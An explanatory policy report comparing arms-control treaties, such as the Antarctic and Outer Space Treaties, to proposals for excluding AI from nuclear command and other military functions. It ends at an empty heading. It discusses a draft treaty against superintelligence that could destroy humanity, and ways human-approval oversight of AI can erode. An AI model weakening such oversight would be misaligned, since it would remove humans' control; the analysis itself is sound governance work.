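# Treaties that keep AI out of specific domains

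## What it means to keep AI out of a domain

Many arms control agreements limit a weapon everywhere, by capping its numbers or banning its production. A smaller number are domain exclusions, which bar a technology from a defined place, system or function and leave it legal elsewhere. For example, treaties ban military bases in Antarctica and nuclear weapons in orbit, on the ocean floor and in several inhabited regions, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals.

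Keeping artificial intelligence (AI) out of specific domains is an attractive approach because the two states that lead in the technology are competing to improve it. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that around the two countries' White House summit in September 2026, President Donald Trump argued for unfettered development to keep the American lead, while President Xi Jinping wanted AI to stay "always under human control". If states will not limit how capable AI becomes, they might still agree on where it may not be used.

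Two months later, in Shenzhen, the same two leaders apparently agreed on something of the kind. The only detail comes from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", regardless of their competition for AI supremacy. The rule covers only the launching of military operations and does not limit how capable either country's AI can be. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the rule will work.

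### The alternative: banning the capability

A capability ban forbids building or having a technology above some level, wherever it operates. A detailed recent example for AI is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

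The draft limits how much arithmetic can go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as one multiplication. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it started. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

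Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they count operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The count becomes a less reliable measure of ability as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the monitored range. So the draft also restricts research into better algorithms, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees the same weakness in a cap on computing power alone, because better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under the cap.

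Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, though the idea of a ceiling has found some support in industry. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The parties to that agreement would be companies rather than states.

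The draft treaty's technical authority could exempt self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for training above the ceiling. A domain exclusion reverses the default by permitting AI everywhere except in the domains it names. National lawmakers already lean this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where AI middle powers prohibit general-purpose AI at all, they mostly prohibit certain uses, while the international debate on "red lines" for AI concentrates on capabilities. It also found little national practice for negotiators to build on in the areas where the potential harm is worst.

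### Places and functions

The excluded domain can be a place, such as a continent or an orbit, or a function, such as the decision to launch a missile. Defining the domain as a place works well when the treaty bans an object. For example, somebody has to put a missile launcher on the seabed, and other states can go there and look for it.

An AI model can run on thousands of machines at once and control a device from another continent, so it has a location only in a limited sense. If states banned AI from orbit, a satellite's owner could comply by running the model on the ground and sending its commands up by radio, and the satellite would behave much as before. A rule that no AI may choose a satellite's targets would apply whether the model ran in orbit or on the ground, because it restricts what the software does.

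With that better fit, however, outsiders can see less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth observe that a "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one, and that an adversary probably couldn't see whether a state was respecting limits on AI in nuclear command. Whether technical methods could make up for this is a large, separate question.

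### Three strengths of rule

An exclusion of function also has to specify how much AI to allow. The alarm on a power station's steam turbine illustrates the choices better than a missile does. Sensors measure the temperature and vibration of the turbine's shaft bearings, and if a bearing overheats, a person or an automatic system has to stop the turbine before it is wrecked.

The strictest rule is an absence rule, which bans all AI components of a defined kind from the system. For example, an engineer could set a fixed limit of 110 °C for a turbine, a bell would ring when the temperature reading passed it, and the operator would decide what to do. But the rule does not guarantee that a person decides. A simple relay could shut the turbine down at 120 °C with nobody in the room and still comply, because a relay is not AI.

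Under an advice-only rule, AI may inform the people who decide, but it has no technical means of triggering an action. For example, a trained model in a power station might read several hundred sensors and warn the operator on screen that a turbine bearing will probably fail within the hour, but no cable or network path connects the model to the steam valves. If the operator has stepped out, the turbine keeps running and may be destroyed.

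A human-approval rule allows more, because AI may prepare an action and then carry it out once a person has authorised it. The model draws up the shutdown sequence, the operator presses a button to approve it, and the software closes the valves and disconnects the generator. This is quicker, but the barrier between the model and the valves may be only a permission setting that an engineer could change in minutes. An operator who has approved many actions without a problem may also stop reading the screen before pressing the button.

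Statements about AI and weapons differ in strength in the same way. In *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), a paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury suggested that nuclear powers pledge never to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support the launch decision and transmit launch orders. Read literally, the pledge is an absence rule. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). An advice-only rule would satisfy that sentence and so, on most readings, would a human-approval rule. Bessent's word for the 2026 understanding, "involved", is looser still, and might cover an officer who only watches the screen.

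The absence rule also makes it necessary to decide what counts as AI, which is difficult. Scharre and Lamberth argue in the CNAS study that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Scher and colleagues admit that the definition of AI they drafted may be broad enough to include spellcheckers. The two weaker rules depend less on the definition, because compliance is judged by whether a person stands between the software and the action.

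### Arguments for and against

The main argument for excluding AI from specific domains is that it restricts little else. Hospitals, factories and research laboratories can keep using AI, as can armed forces outside the closed domain. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list forgone benefits and costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their own plan. States have also found narrow limits easier to tolerate in the past. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) covers European treaties signed between 1868 and 1936 on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing, none of which was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The modern ban on blinding lasers is narrower still, since it covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves armies free to use ones that dazzle temporarily. Acting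 early may also help, because armed forces give up a weapon more readily before they depend on it.

An exclusion that is easy to accept may change little, however. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to keep AI out of the nuclear launch decision because neither would ever have considered handing that decision over. If so, their statement changed nothing. The argument is persuasive about presidents but less so about the systems beneath them, because a leader who keeps the final decision may still be acting on warnings that software has sorted and ranked. An exclusion that covered those systems would be harder to accept but would have more effect.

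A party to an exclusion can keep building better models for every other purpose, and the agreement does not address dangers that do not depend on where a model runs. A superintelligence of the kind Scher and colleagues fear would be as dangerous in a commercial data centre as in a missile base. Even within the domain it covers, an exclusion is vulnerable to leakage, in which restricted activity moves to places, functions or actors outside the agreement, and to breakout, in which a party that had been complying rapidly returns to the prohibited activity. The CNAS study warns that a state could install a software update after the inspectors leave, which would be far faster than building missiles or enrichment plants.

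How quickly a state could break such a rule depends on the systems around the model. AI Frontiers describes American nuclear command as a multibillion-dollar architecture three generations old, and rewiring a system like that would take time. This is a reason, where the stakes are highest, to prefer a rule that limits AI to giving advice over one that lets it act with human approval. To break the advice-only rule, a state has to build a connection that does not exist, whereas it may only have to switch off a prompt to break the approval rule.

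Complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow it in some circumstances and forbid it in others, according to the CNAS study. Keeping AI out of a domain is a rule of the second kind. The classic failure of such a rule is the law that required submarines to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. A submarine that obeyed was vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship. Yet the prohibitions on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon succeeded, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to a clear line and the low military value of those places. Nuclear command is a mixed case, because states could draw the line in peacetime but place a very high value on what it would cover.

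### What makes arms control succeed

In the same study, Scharre and Lamberth derive two groups of conditions from this record, desirability and feasibility. They judge desirability, or how much states want a limit, by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". Feasibility is whether the limit can work once states want it, and it has four parts.

| Condition | The question it asks | An example from the record |
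|---|---|---|
| Military value (desirability) | What would a state lose by giving this up? | Nuclear weapons have proved too useful for their owners to abandon |
| Horribleness (desirability) | Is it cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising? | Permanent blinding by laser struck states as needless suffering |
| Clarity (feasibility) | Can everyone tell what the rule forbids? | An 1899 ban covered gas in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters |
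| Ability to comply (feasibility) | Can armed forces keep the rule in practice? | German bombers hit central London by mistake in 1940, and restraint over cities collapsed |
| Verification (feasibility) | Can each party judge whether the others comply? | The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missiles by satellite |
| Number of states (feasibility) | How many have to agree? | Two were enough for the main Cold War missile treaties |

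Whether states give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept the bomb, even though it is more horrible.

Verification, or checking whether other parties are complying, matters because states hold back largely for fear of retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Lamberth and Scharre also find that whether an agreement is legally binding has had little influence on its success, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. By that standard, the vagueness of what Trump and Xi agreed is a bigger problem than any lack of a signed text.

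Exclusions may have an advantage over broader limits on AI because they need fewer participants. A general restriction needs a great many because so many countries and companies can use the technology, whereas a rule about nuclear command needs only the governments that have nuclear weapons. If some of those governments don't join, the treaty has partial membership, meaning that states able to do the prohibited thing remain outside it. In the RSIS paper, Cleobury expects this problem with a binding treaty on military AI, which many countries would sign but which would achieve little if the main military users stayed away.

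These conditions have become a common way of choosing targets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for AI arms control often look for specific, well-defined capabilities that states would want to limit and could feasibly verify. However, the conditions are drawn from history and have no numerical weights. They may also reflect hindsight, because once a ban has lasted for decades, it is easy to conclude that the weapon was never worth much. With AI, governments have to judge the technology's worth in advance, while their armed forces are still finding out how useful it is. States in that position have tended to avoid committing to limits.

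## The Antarctic Treaty: a demilitarised continent open to inspection

The Antarctic Treaty, the first arms control agreement of the Cold War, banned military activity in Antarctica. Twelve governments signed it in 1959, before any of them depended on the continent for their defence. The treaty does not restrict soldiers and military aircraft elsewhere, and even in Antarctica it allows them to support scientific work. It is therefore a precedent for restricting what people and equipment may be used for, as well as where.

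### Why twelve states signed

By the 1950s seven countries claimed territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, but both maintained that they had grounds to. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. William Muntean, a former American diplomat who led an inspection of Antarctic stations in 2020, writes in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* that violence between the three countries was becoming more likely.

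During the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958, scientists from the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa worked in and around Antarctica. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes how President Dwight Eisenhower used this cooperation to open talks among the twelve countries. They signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force in 1961. By April 2026 it had 58 parties, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

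The countries closest to Antarctica feared that somebody would launch conventional forces from it, or test nuclear weapons or dump nuclear waste there. The United States also wanted to use Antarctica to try on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union was refusing in other arms negotiations. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the treaty would give "practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection". The United States hoped this experience would help with later agreements on nuclear testing and surprise attack.

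### What the treaty forbids and permits

The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south latitude. Article I reserves this area for "peaceful purposes only" and bans "any measures of a military nature", giving bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. Muntean stresses in the CSIS paper that the ban is wider than these examples. The same article allows military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose, because armed forces own many of the ships and aircraft that polar scientists need. For example, a military transport plane may bring scientists to a station but may not take part in a military exercise in the area.

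Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. A reactor that powers a station is legal. The article does not mention storing nuclear weapons, but Article I rules that out as a military measure.

Article IV freezes the territorial claims. It rules out any new claim, or any enlargement of an old one, while the treaty is in force (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Nothing a state does in the meantime can strengthen or weaken a claim, so a country can run a station on land that another country claims without either of them conceding anything. The freeze also explains why the claimants wanted the military bans. They could not police the territory they claimed, and Muntean argues that they insisted on Articles I and V so that nobody could threaten their homelands from there.

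Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* gives the right to inspect to the consultative parties, which are the original twelve and 17 others that have shown a substantial research programme. The text published by the United Nations gives their observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station, installation and piece of equipment. Observers may also board ships and aircraft where they load or unload in Antarctica, and may observe any area from the air. Under Article VIII, observers are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction while they do this work, so the state that runs a station cannot arrest them.

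The other 29 parties accept the same restrictions but may not inspect. Promotion to consultative status, which would let them inspect, requires consensus. At the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, the parties could not agree to requests from Belarus, Canada and Türkiye (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, 2026).

Article VII also requires every party to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. Inspectors can then compare what they find with what the state declared.

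### The inspection record

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964, inspecting stations including two Soviet ones. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the American team that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. The United States then published its findings, partly to show the Soviet Union that an inspection need not be hostile.

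By early 2024 the treaty's secretariat had recorded 60 inspections. The United States has made the most, but sources differ on the total. The CSIS paper gives 17 up to 2020, while *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) counts the January 2026 visit as the sixteenth. The United Kingdom has made only eight but has covered 138 sites, more than any other country. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. China has made two, in 1990 and 2015. Russia made two jointly with the United States in 2012, when their relations were better.

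Before its 2020 inspection, for example, the United States sent the other parties the names of its inspectors in December 2019, but not their destinations. About 36 hours before reaching the first station, the team told the three stations on its route that it was coming. Most inspectors give some warning of this kind, which Press and McGee attribute to safety. In that time a station could hide small items such as rifles, but not a runway or a radar.

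The team visited a South Korean station, an Italian one and a Chinese one, later named Qinling, that was then under construction on Inexpressible Island. All three gave the inspectors access to every part of their premises. The inspectors found no weapons, explosives or military equipment, and no breach of the rule on peaceful use. They met military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which is legal. Their main concern was that an emergency at one of these stations might draw on the limited resources of the large American base at McMurdo. They also urged China to submit a final environmental evaluation for its station, which it did in October 2021.

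Australian observers inspected six stations in January and February 2020, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. One observer recalled that no station had restricted their access, and a senior program official said the places they saw met the treaty's fundamental requirements.

These good results cover only the stations that inspectors reached. In 2017 the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States presented the *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* to the treaty meeting, which listed dozens of stations and camps that nobody had inspected since 1998. Many were small sites open only in summer, but some were permanent stations.

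| Station | Operator | Opened | Season | Last inspection, as of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrano II | Argentina | 1955 | Year-round | 1982 |
| Orcadas | Argentina | 1904 | Year-round | 1994 |
| Mirny | Russia | 1956 | Year-round | 1994 |
| Dumont d'Urville | France | 1956 | Year-round | 1994 |
| Progress | Russia | 1989 | Year-round | Never |
| Dome Fuji | Japan | 1995 | Summer | Never |
| Kunlun | China | 2009 | Summer | Never |

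Inspectors have since filled some of the gaps. In January 2026, an American team inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, the rocky stretch of the East Antarctic coast where Progress station stands. The visit took five days, and the Department of Defense took part, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy.

The main obstacle to inspection is cost. A right of access is of little use to a country without ships and aircraft that can reach the station, and France told the 2017 group that money and transport hold some countries back. The Republic of Korea's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections* (2016) found that a few well-equipped parties organise most inspections, that the choice of sites can depend on how easy they are to reach, and that inspectors may visit similar sites repeatedly. Countries with territorial claims also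 tend to inspect within the areas they claim, and Argentina and Chile have made all their inspections there. Aerial observation could cover more places, and Australia used it in 2010 to look at Molodezhnaya, a Russian station, but most inspectors still go in person.

Inspection reports are not binding. Argentina pointed out in 2017 that a report's recommendations are only the opinion of the country that wrote it. The system therefore relies on publicity and on each state's wish to reassure the others.

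Advance notice has worked less well. Since 2012 the parties have filed their information in a shared online system, but by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had submitted an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party fills in the section on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. At their Hiroshima meeting, the parties adopted a resolution urging governments to try harder to submit the required information.

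### Equipment with two uses

Current disputes are about equipment with both civilian and military uses. For example, an antenna in Antarctica can collect data on sea ice or warships many times a day from a satellite in polar orbit, because the satellite passes near the South Pole on every circuit.

Most of the suspicion falls on China. Rappler reported that a Chinese state aerospace company had won a 43.95 million yuan (about $6.5 million) contract to build satellite ground stations at the Zhongshan research base. A state-controlled newspaper described the project as part of a plan to develop China's marine economy. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, says Antarctica may also be useful for intercepting other countries' communications. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, finds that China's stations play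 an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space.

Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the American administration believed China was militarising some bases and had undeclared military personnel there, but he offered no evidence. China's embassy in Washington replied that the country's activities are "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System", the Modern War Institute reports. Even if Gray is right about the personnel, their presence would prove little, because soldiers are allowed to work in Antarctica and hardly any country declares them properly.

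An analysis of the Qinling station for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, casts doubt on the spying claims. According to the analysis, Inexpressible Island is a poor place from which to listen to Australia and New Zealand, since many countries in South-East Asia and the Pacific are closer, though a ground station there would slightly improve the accuracy of China's maritime reconnaissance satellites. Research and logistics, which the treaty permits, also need satellite links and accurate positions.

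The American inspection of January 2026 covered some of the stations at issue. The parties welcomed the inspection report at Hiroshima, but the host's communiqué does not describe what the inspectors found. The most detailed American findings on a Chinese station still date from 2020, when Qinling was under construction.

Russia's seismic surveys raise a similar problem. A survey ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes, which help geologists reconstruct the continent's history and oil companies decide where to drill. The 1991 environmental protocol bans mining but exempts scientific research, and Russia maintains that its surveys are scientific. The Sea Power Centre's *Russia and China in Antarctica and the Southern Ocean*, published by the Australian navy, treats suspected dual-purpose activity by both countries as a long-term problem for the region.

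Some academics and think tanks conclude that the inspection system is outdated because it cannot detect dual-use technology. Press and McGee do not settle that argument, but they defend inspections as a source of mutual assurance. The critics are right that inspections can miss some dual uses. An inspector can photograph an antenna and ask what it is for, but whether its use is peaceful may depend on who later reads the data in another country. Rules that restrict what AI does, wherever the software runs, would face the same difficulty.

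### Why the treaty has lasted

The usual explanation for the treaty, which the CNAS study of arms control relies on in part, is that Antarctica has little military value. In 1959 this was true mainly for the two superpowers, the states that could have made the most military use of it. A missile base there would have been extremely expensive to supply, and they could threaten each other more easily from home or from submarines. But the continent's neighbours feared attack from it, and three countries were close to fighting over part of it.

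The history of satellite equipment in Antarctica supports this explanation. Space is the one field in which the continent has become more useful to armed forces, and it is also where the parties agree least about what counts as peaceful. OSW sees competition in space as a reason for China's interest in Antarctica, but the Lowy Institute's *As China’s space technology advances, Antarctica’s relevance may be frozen out* suggests that the continent may come to matter less. A sharp rise in its military value would be a new test for the treaty.

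An exclusion of AI would share this advantage only if it were as narrow as the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. States would have to give up much more if the rule also barred AI from analysing warnings or controlling satellites.

The freeze on territorial claims also helped, because it removed a reason to send troops. AI involves no territorial dispute, but negotiators could use similar wording. An agreement on AI in nuclear command might state that countries that join concede nothing about wider limits on AI, just as countries that run stations in Antarctica concede nothing about who owns the land.

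A base is also hard to hide on an empty continent. CIMSEC's *Increase Collaboration with South America to Protect U.S. Antarctic Interests* lists the six countries with more than 200 beds there. Together they have 48 stations with room for about 3,300 people, and nearly everything at those stations arrived by ship or aircraft. Construction is also slow. China began work at Qinling in 2017 and opened the station in 2024, and American inspectors visited the site between those dates. An inspection every few years is enough to catch a military base being built, but software can change far too quickly for that schedule.

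Antarctica is easy to inspect partly because it has little military value. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors there while refusing them at home, presumably because it had much less to hide in Antarctica. Nuclear command centres are among a state's most secret places, so states might not open them as readily to verify an AI exclusion. Power stations and water works would be easier to open to foreign inspectors, but they far outnumber Antarctic stations.

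## The Outer Space Treaty: no nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit. By August 2026 it had 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China (Secure World Foundation, 2026). The superpowers accepted the ban with no right to inspect each other's satellites, even though orbit was already far more useful to them than Antarctica.

The treaty's negotiators knew that a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The explosion created a belt of trapped electrons around the Earth, and at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks were damaged (Huber, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, 2026). In October 1963 the United States and the Soviet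 Union promised, through a UN resolution, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the treaty made that promise legally binding.

### What Article IV forbids and permits

In the first sentence of Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, states promise not to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to install such weapons on celestial bodies, including the Moon, or station them in space "in any other manner", which would cover a bomb in orbit around the Sun, for example. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but the term usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

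The rest of the article is stricter but applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may use them only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres there. These rules closely follow the Antarctic Treaty, and both treaties allow military personnel to take part in research.

| | Orbit around the Earth | The Moon and other celestial bodies |
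|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Banned | Banned |
| Tests of conventional weapons | Legal | Banned |
| Military installations and manoeuvres | Legal | Banned |
| Right to visit | None | Yes, if reciprocal |

The treaty therefore allows much military activity in space. A ballistic missile may carry a nuclear warhead through space on its way to a target. Armed forces may use satellites to spy, communicate and watch for missile launches. Conventional weapons in orbit are legal under the usual reading, though some analysts think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful use rule out all weapons.

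Article IV also bans only placing weapons in space, so a government may design a nuclear-armed satellite, build it and keep it in a warehouse. Mallory Stewart, then a senior State Department official, contrasted this with other arms control treaties that cover development, in a discussion published as CSIS's *The Nuclear Option* (2024).

### Visits to the Moon but not to orbit

Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice. In the 1966 negotiations, the United States asked for open access on the Antarctic model. The Soviet Union objected that visits could be unsafe and wanted them arranged beforehand. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the Americans gave way because they thought anyone using safety as an excuse to avoid inspection would be easy to spot.

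This was a minor concession, since nobody had yet landed on the Moon. NASA considered how it might carry out an inspection there and concluded that its astronauts could land only near the lunar equator and go no more than half a mile from their spacecraft.

Neither government proposed any access to satellites in orbit. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access became a requirement. They were protecting the country's spy satellites, which were so secret that until 1992 the government did not admit that the agency running them existed.

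This was a change of policy, because President Eisenhower had insisted on verification when he proposed a ban in 1960. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes how a committee of defence, intelligence and diplomatic officials then unanimously advised President Kennedy against any ban. They feared that inspectors would expose the spy satellites, and they knew that the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit on its own. Kennedy rejected their advice and asked what American systems might detect without inspections. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told an American official that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection too. Once the American made clear that Washington would not insist on it, the Soviet foreign minister publicly proposed a ban.

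Both sides relied instead on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. These were poor at detecting nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, warned that the United States had no way to verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. Other officials conceded that a few bombs could go undetected but thought this acceptable. They reasoned that a single bomb would not change the balance of power and that a militarily useful force would be too big to hide.

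That reasoning was sound for bombs aimed at the ground, because the United States had about 40 bomber bases and an attacker would have needed many warheads to destroy them. It does not work for weapons aimed at satellites, because a state could now do enormous harm with a single undetected bomb. Huber estimates that one nuclear explosion would immediately reach about 20 per cent of the low-orbit band, and the electrons trapped in Earth's magnetic field could go on damaging satellites for months or years.

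### Less than a full orbit

A dispute about the treaty's wording began within a month after it took effect in October 1967. On 3 November, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing what American officials called a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS.

An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles up. The Soviet rocket put its payload into orbit only about 100 miles up, and a braking rocket would drop it on the target before it completed one orbit. According to the transcript *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), a warhead on this path could avoid some early-warning radars. Defenders could not work out where it would land until the braking rocket fired, about three minutes before impact. The warhead could also approach from the south, over Antarctica, while the main American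 radars faced north.

The method required a smaller warhead and would be much less accurate, so McNamara thought it suited only soft targets such as bombers on the ground. The United States had considered building a similar weapon some years earlier and decided against it.

A reporter asked whether the Soviet Union had agreed to keep weapons out of space. McNamara replied that it had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit", and that a fractional orbit was therefore not a violation. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, pointed out in a memo the next day that the word "full" does not appear in Article IV. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way around the Earth, even if somebody brings it down early.

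Welsh did accept that a test without a warhead was legal, and nobody had evidence that the Soviet tests carried one. Spurgeon Keeny, another White House official, considered this the best argument and wanted colleagues to play down the distinction between partial and full orbits. Stressing it would imply that a Soviet test lasting several orbits was a violation, and they had no plan for responding to such a test if it showed no sign of a warhead.

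The State Department nevertheless took McNamara's argument further, telling American embassies that even a test with a live nuclear warhead would be legal because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Some of its own officials had argued the opposite a few days earlier. The Space Review attributes the lenient reading mainly to diplomacy, because President Johnson's administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered far more important.

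The Soviet Union first deployed fractional orbital missiles in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. The missiles stayed on the ground, and their warheads would have entered orbit only in a war. In 1979, negotiators wrote an explicit ban on these missiles into the SALT II arms treaty, and the Soviet Union had retired its system by 1983.

SALT II has since lapsed, and Russia is again working on a missile that can take the southern route. It tested the missile, called Sarmat, in May 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), an American think tank. When President Vladimir Putin presented the missile in 2018, the State Department accused Russia of violating a different treaty but did not mention Article IV.

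### The alleged Russian weapon

In February 2024 the White House announced that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed. By May, Stewart had said publicly that Russia might be adding nuclear weapons to its anti-satellite programmes, but she stressed that it had not deployed one. Such a weapon could make low Earth orbit unusable for some time, though it would not directly hurt people on the ground.

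A nuclear weapon has become a more appealing way to attack satellite networks because companies now build them from large numbers of satellites. Starlink, the largest, had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. An enemy could shoot them down one at a time with missiles and hardly affect the service, but a nuclear explosion could disable many at once.

The United States is most suspicious of Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that it orbits at about 2,000 kilometres, where the only other known satellites are 11 dead ones. Russia says the satellite is testing how electronics withstand radiation. Stewart found this implausible because the radiation there is stronger than in most low orbits but too weak for accelerated tests. Independent experts told Breaking Defense that the orbit would also suit a radar satellite. Like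 the antennas in Antarctica, the satellite may have more than one purpose.

The German research institute SWP (2025) describes a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live nuclear weapon, although American media have cited officials who believe it carries a dummy warhead. The satellite may no longer work. In April 2025 The Jerusalem Post carried a report that tracking companies had seen it tumbling over the previous year.

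The United States and Japan took the matter to the UN Security Council in April 2024. Their draft resolution would have reaffirmed Article IV and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. The treaty does not forbid developing them. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*. Putin had already said Russia had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in space. The American ambassador asked why a country following the rules would vote against them.

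Russia answered that the resolution should ban all weapons in space. UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* reports that Russia put forward its own text in May, which failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Stewart objected that the Russian approach left "weapon" undefined and did not cover weapons fired at satellites from the ground. These are real problems with the text, but they do not explain why Russia could not also reaffirm a rule it had already accepted.

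The accusation became more specific in November 2026, when three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. The satellite had supposedly been in storage near Moscow for several years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes it as a suspected operational version of Cosmos 2553. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda, and German officials would not confirm them (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Newsweek that he did not think there was evidence of Russia "putting anything nuclear in orbit" (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026).

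The claim that Russia has been developing such a weapon is better supported than the claim that a launch is near. American officials have made the first openly since 2024, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency published an assessment to the same effect. The second rests on unnamed sources. At the end of November there was still no known case of any country putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, according to Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*

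### Checking a suspect satellite

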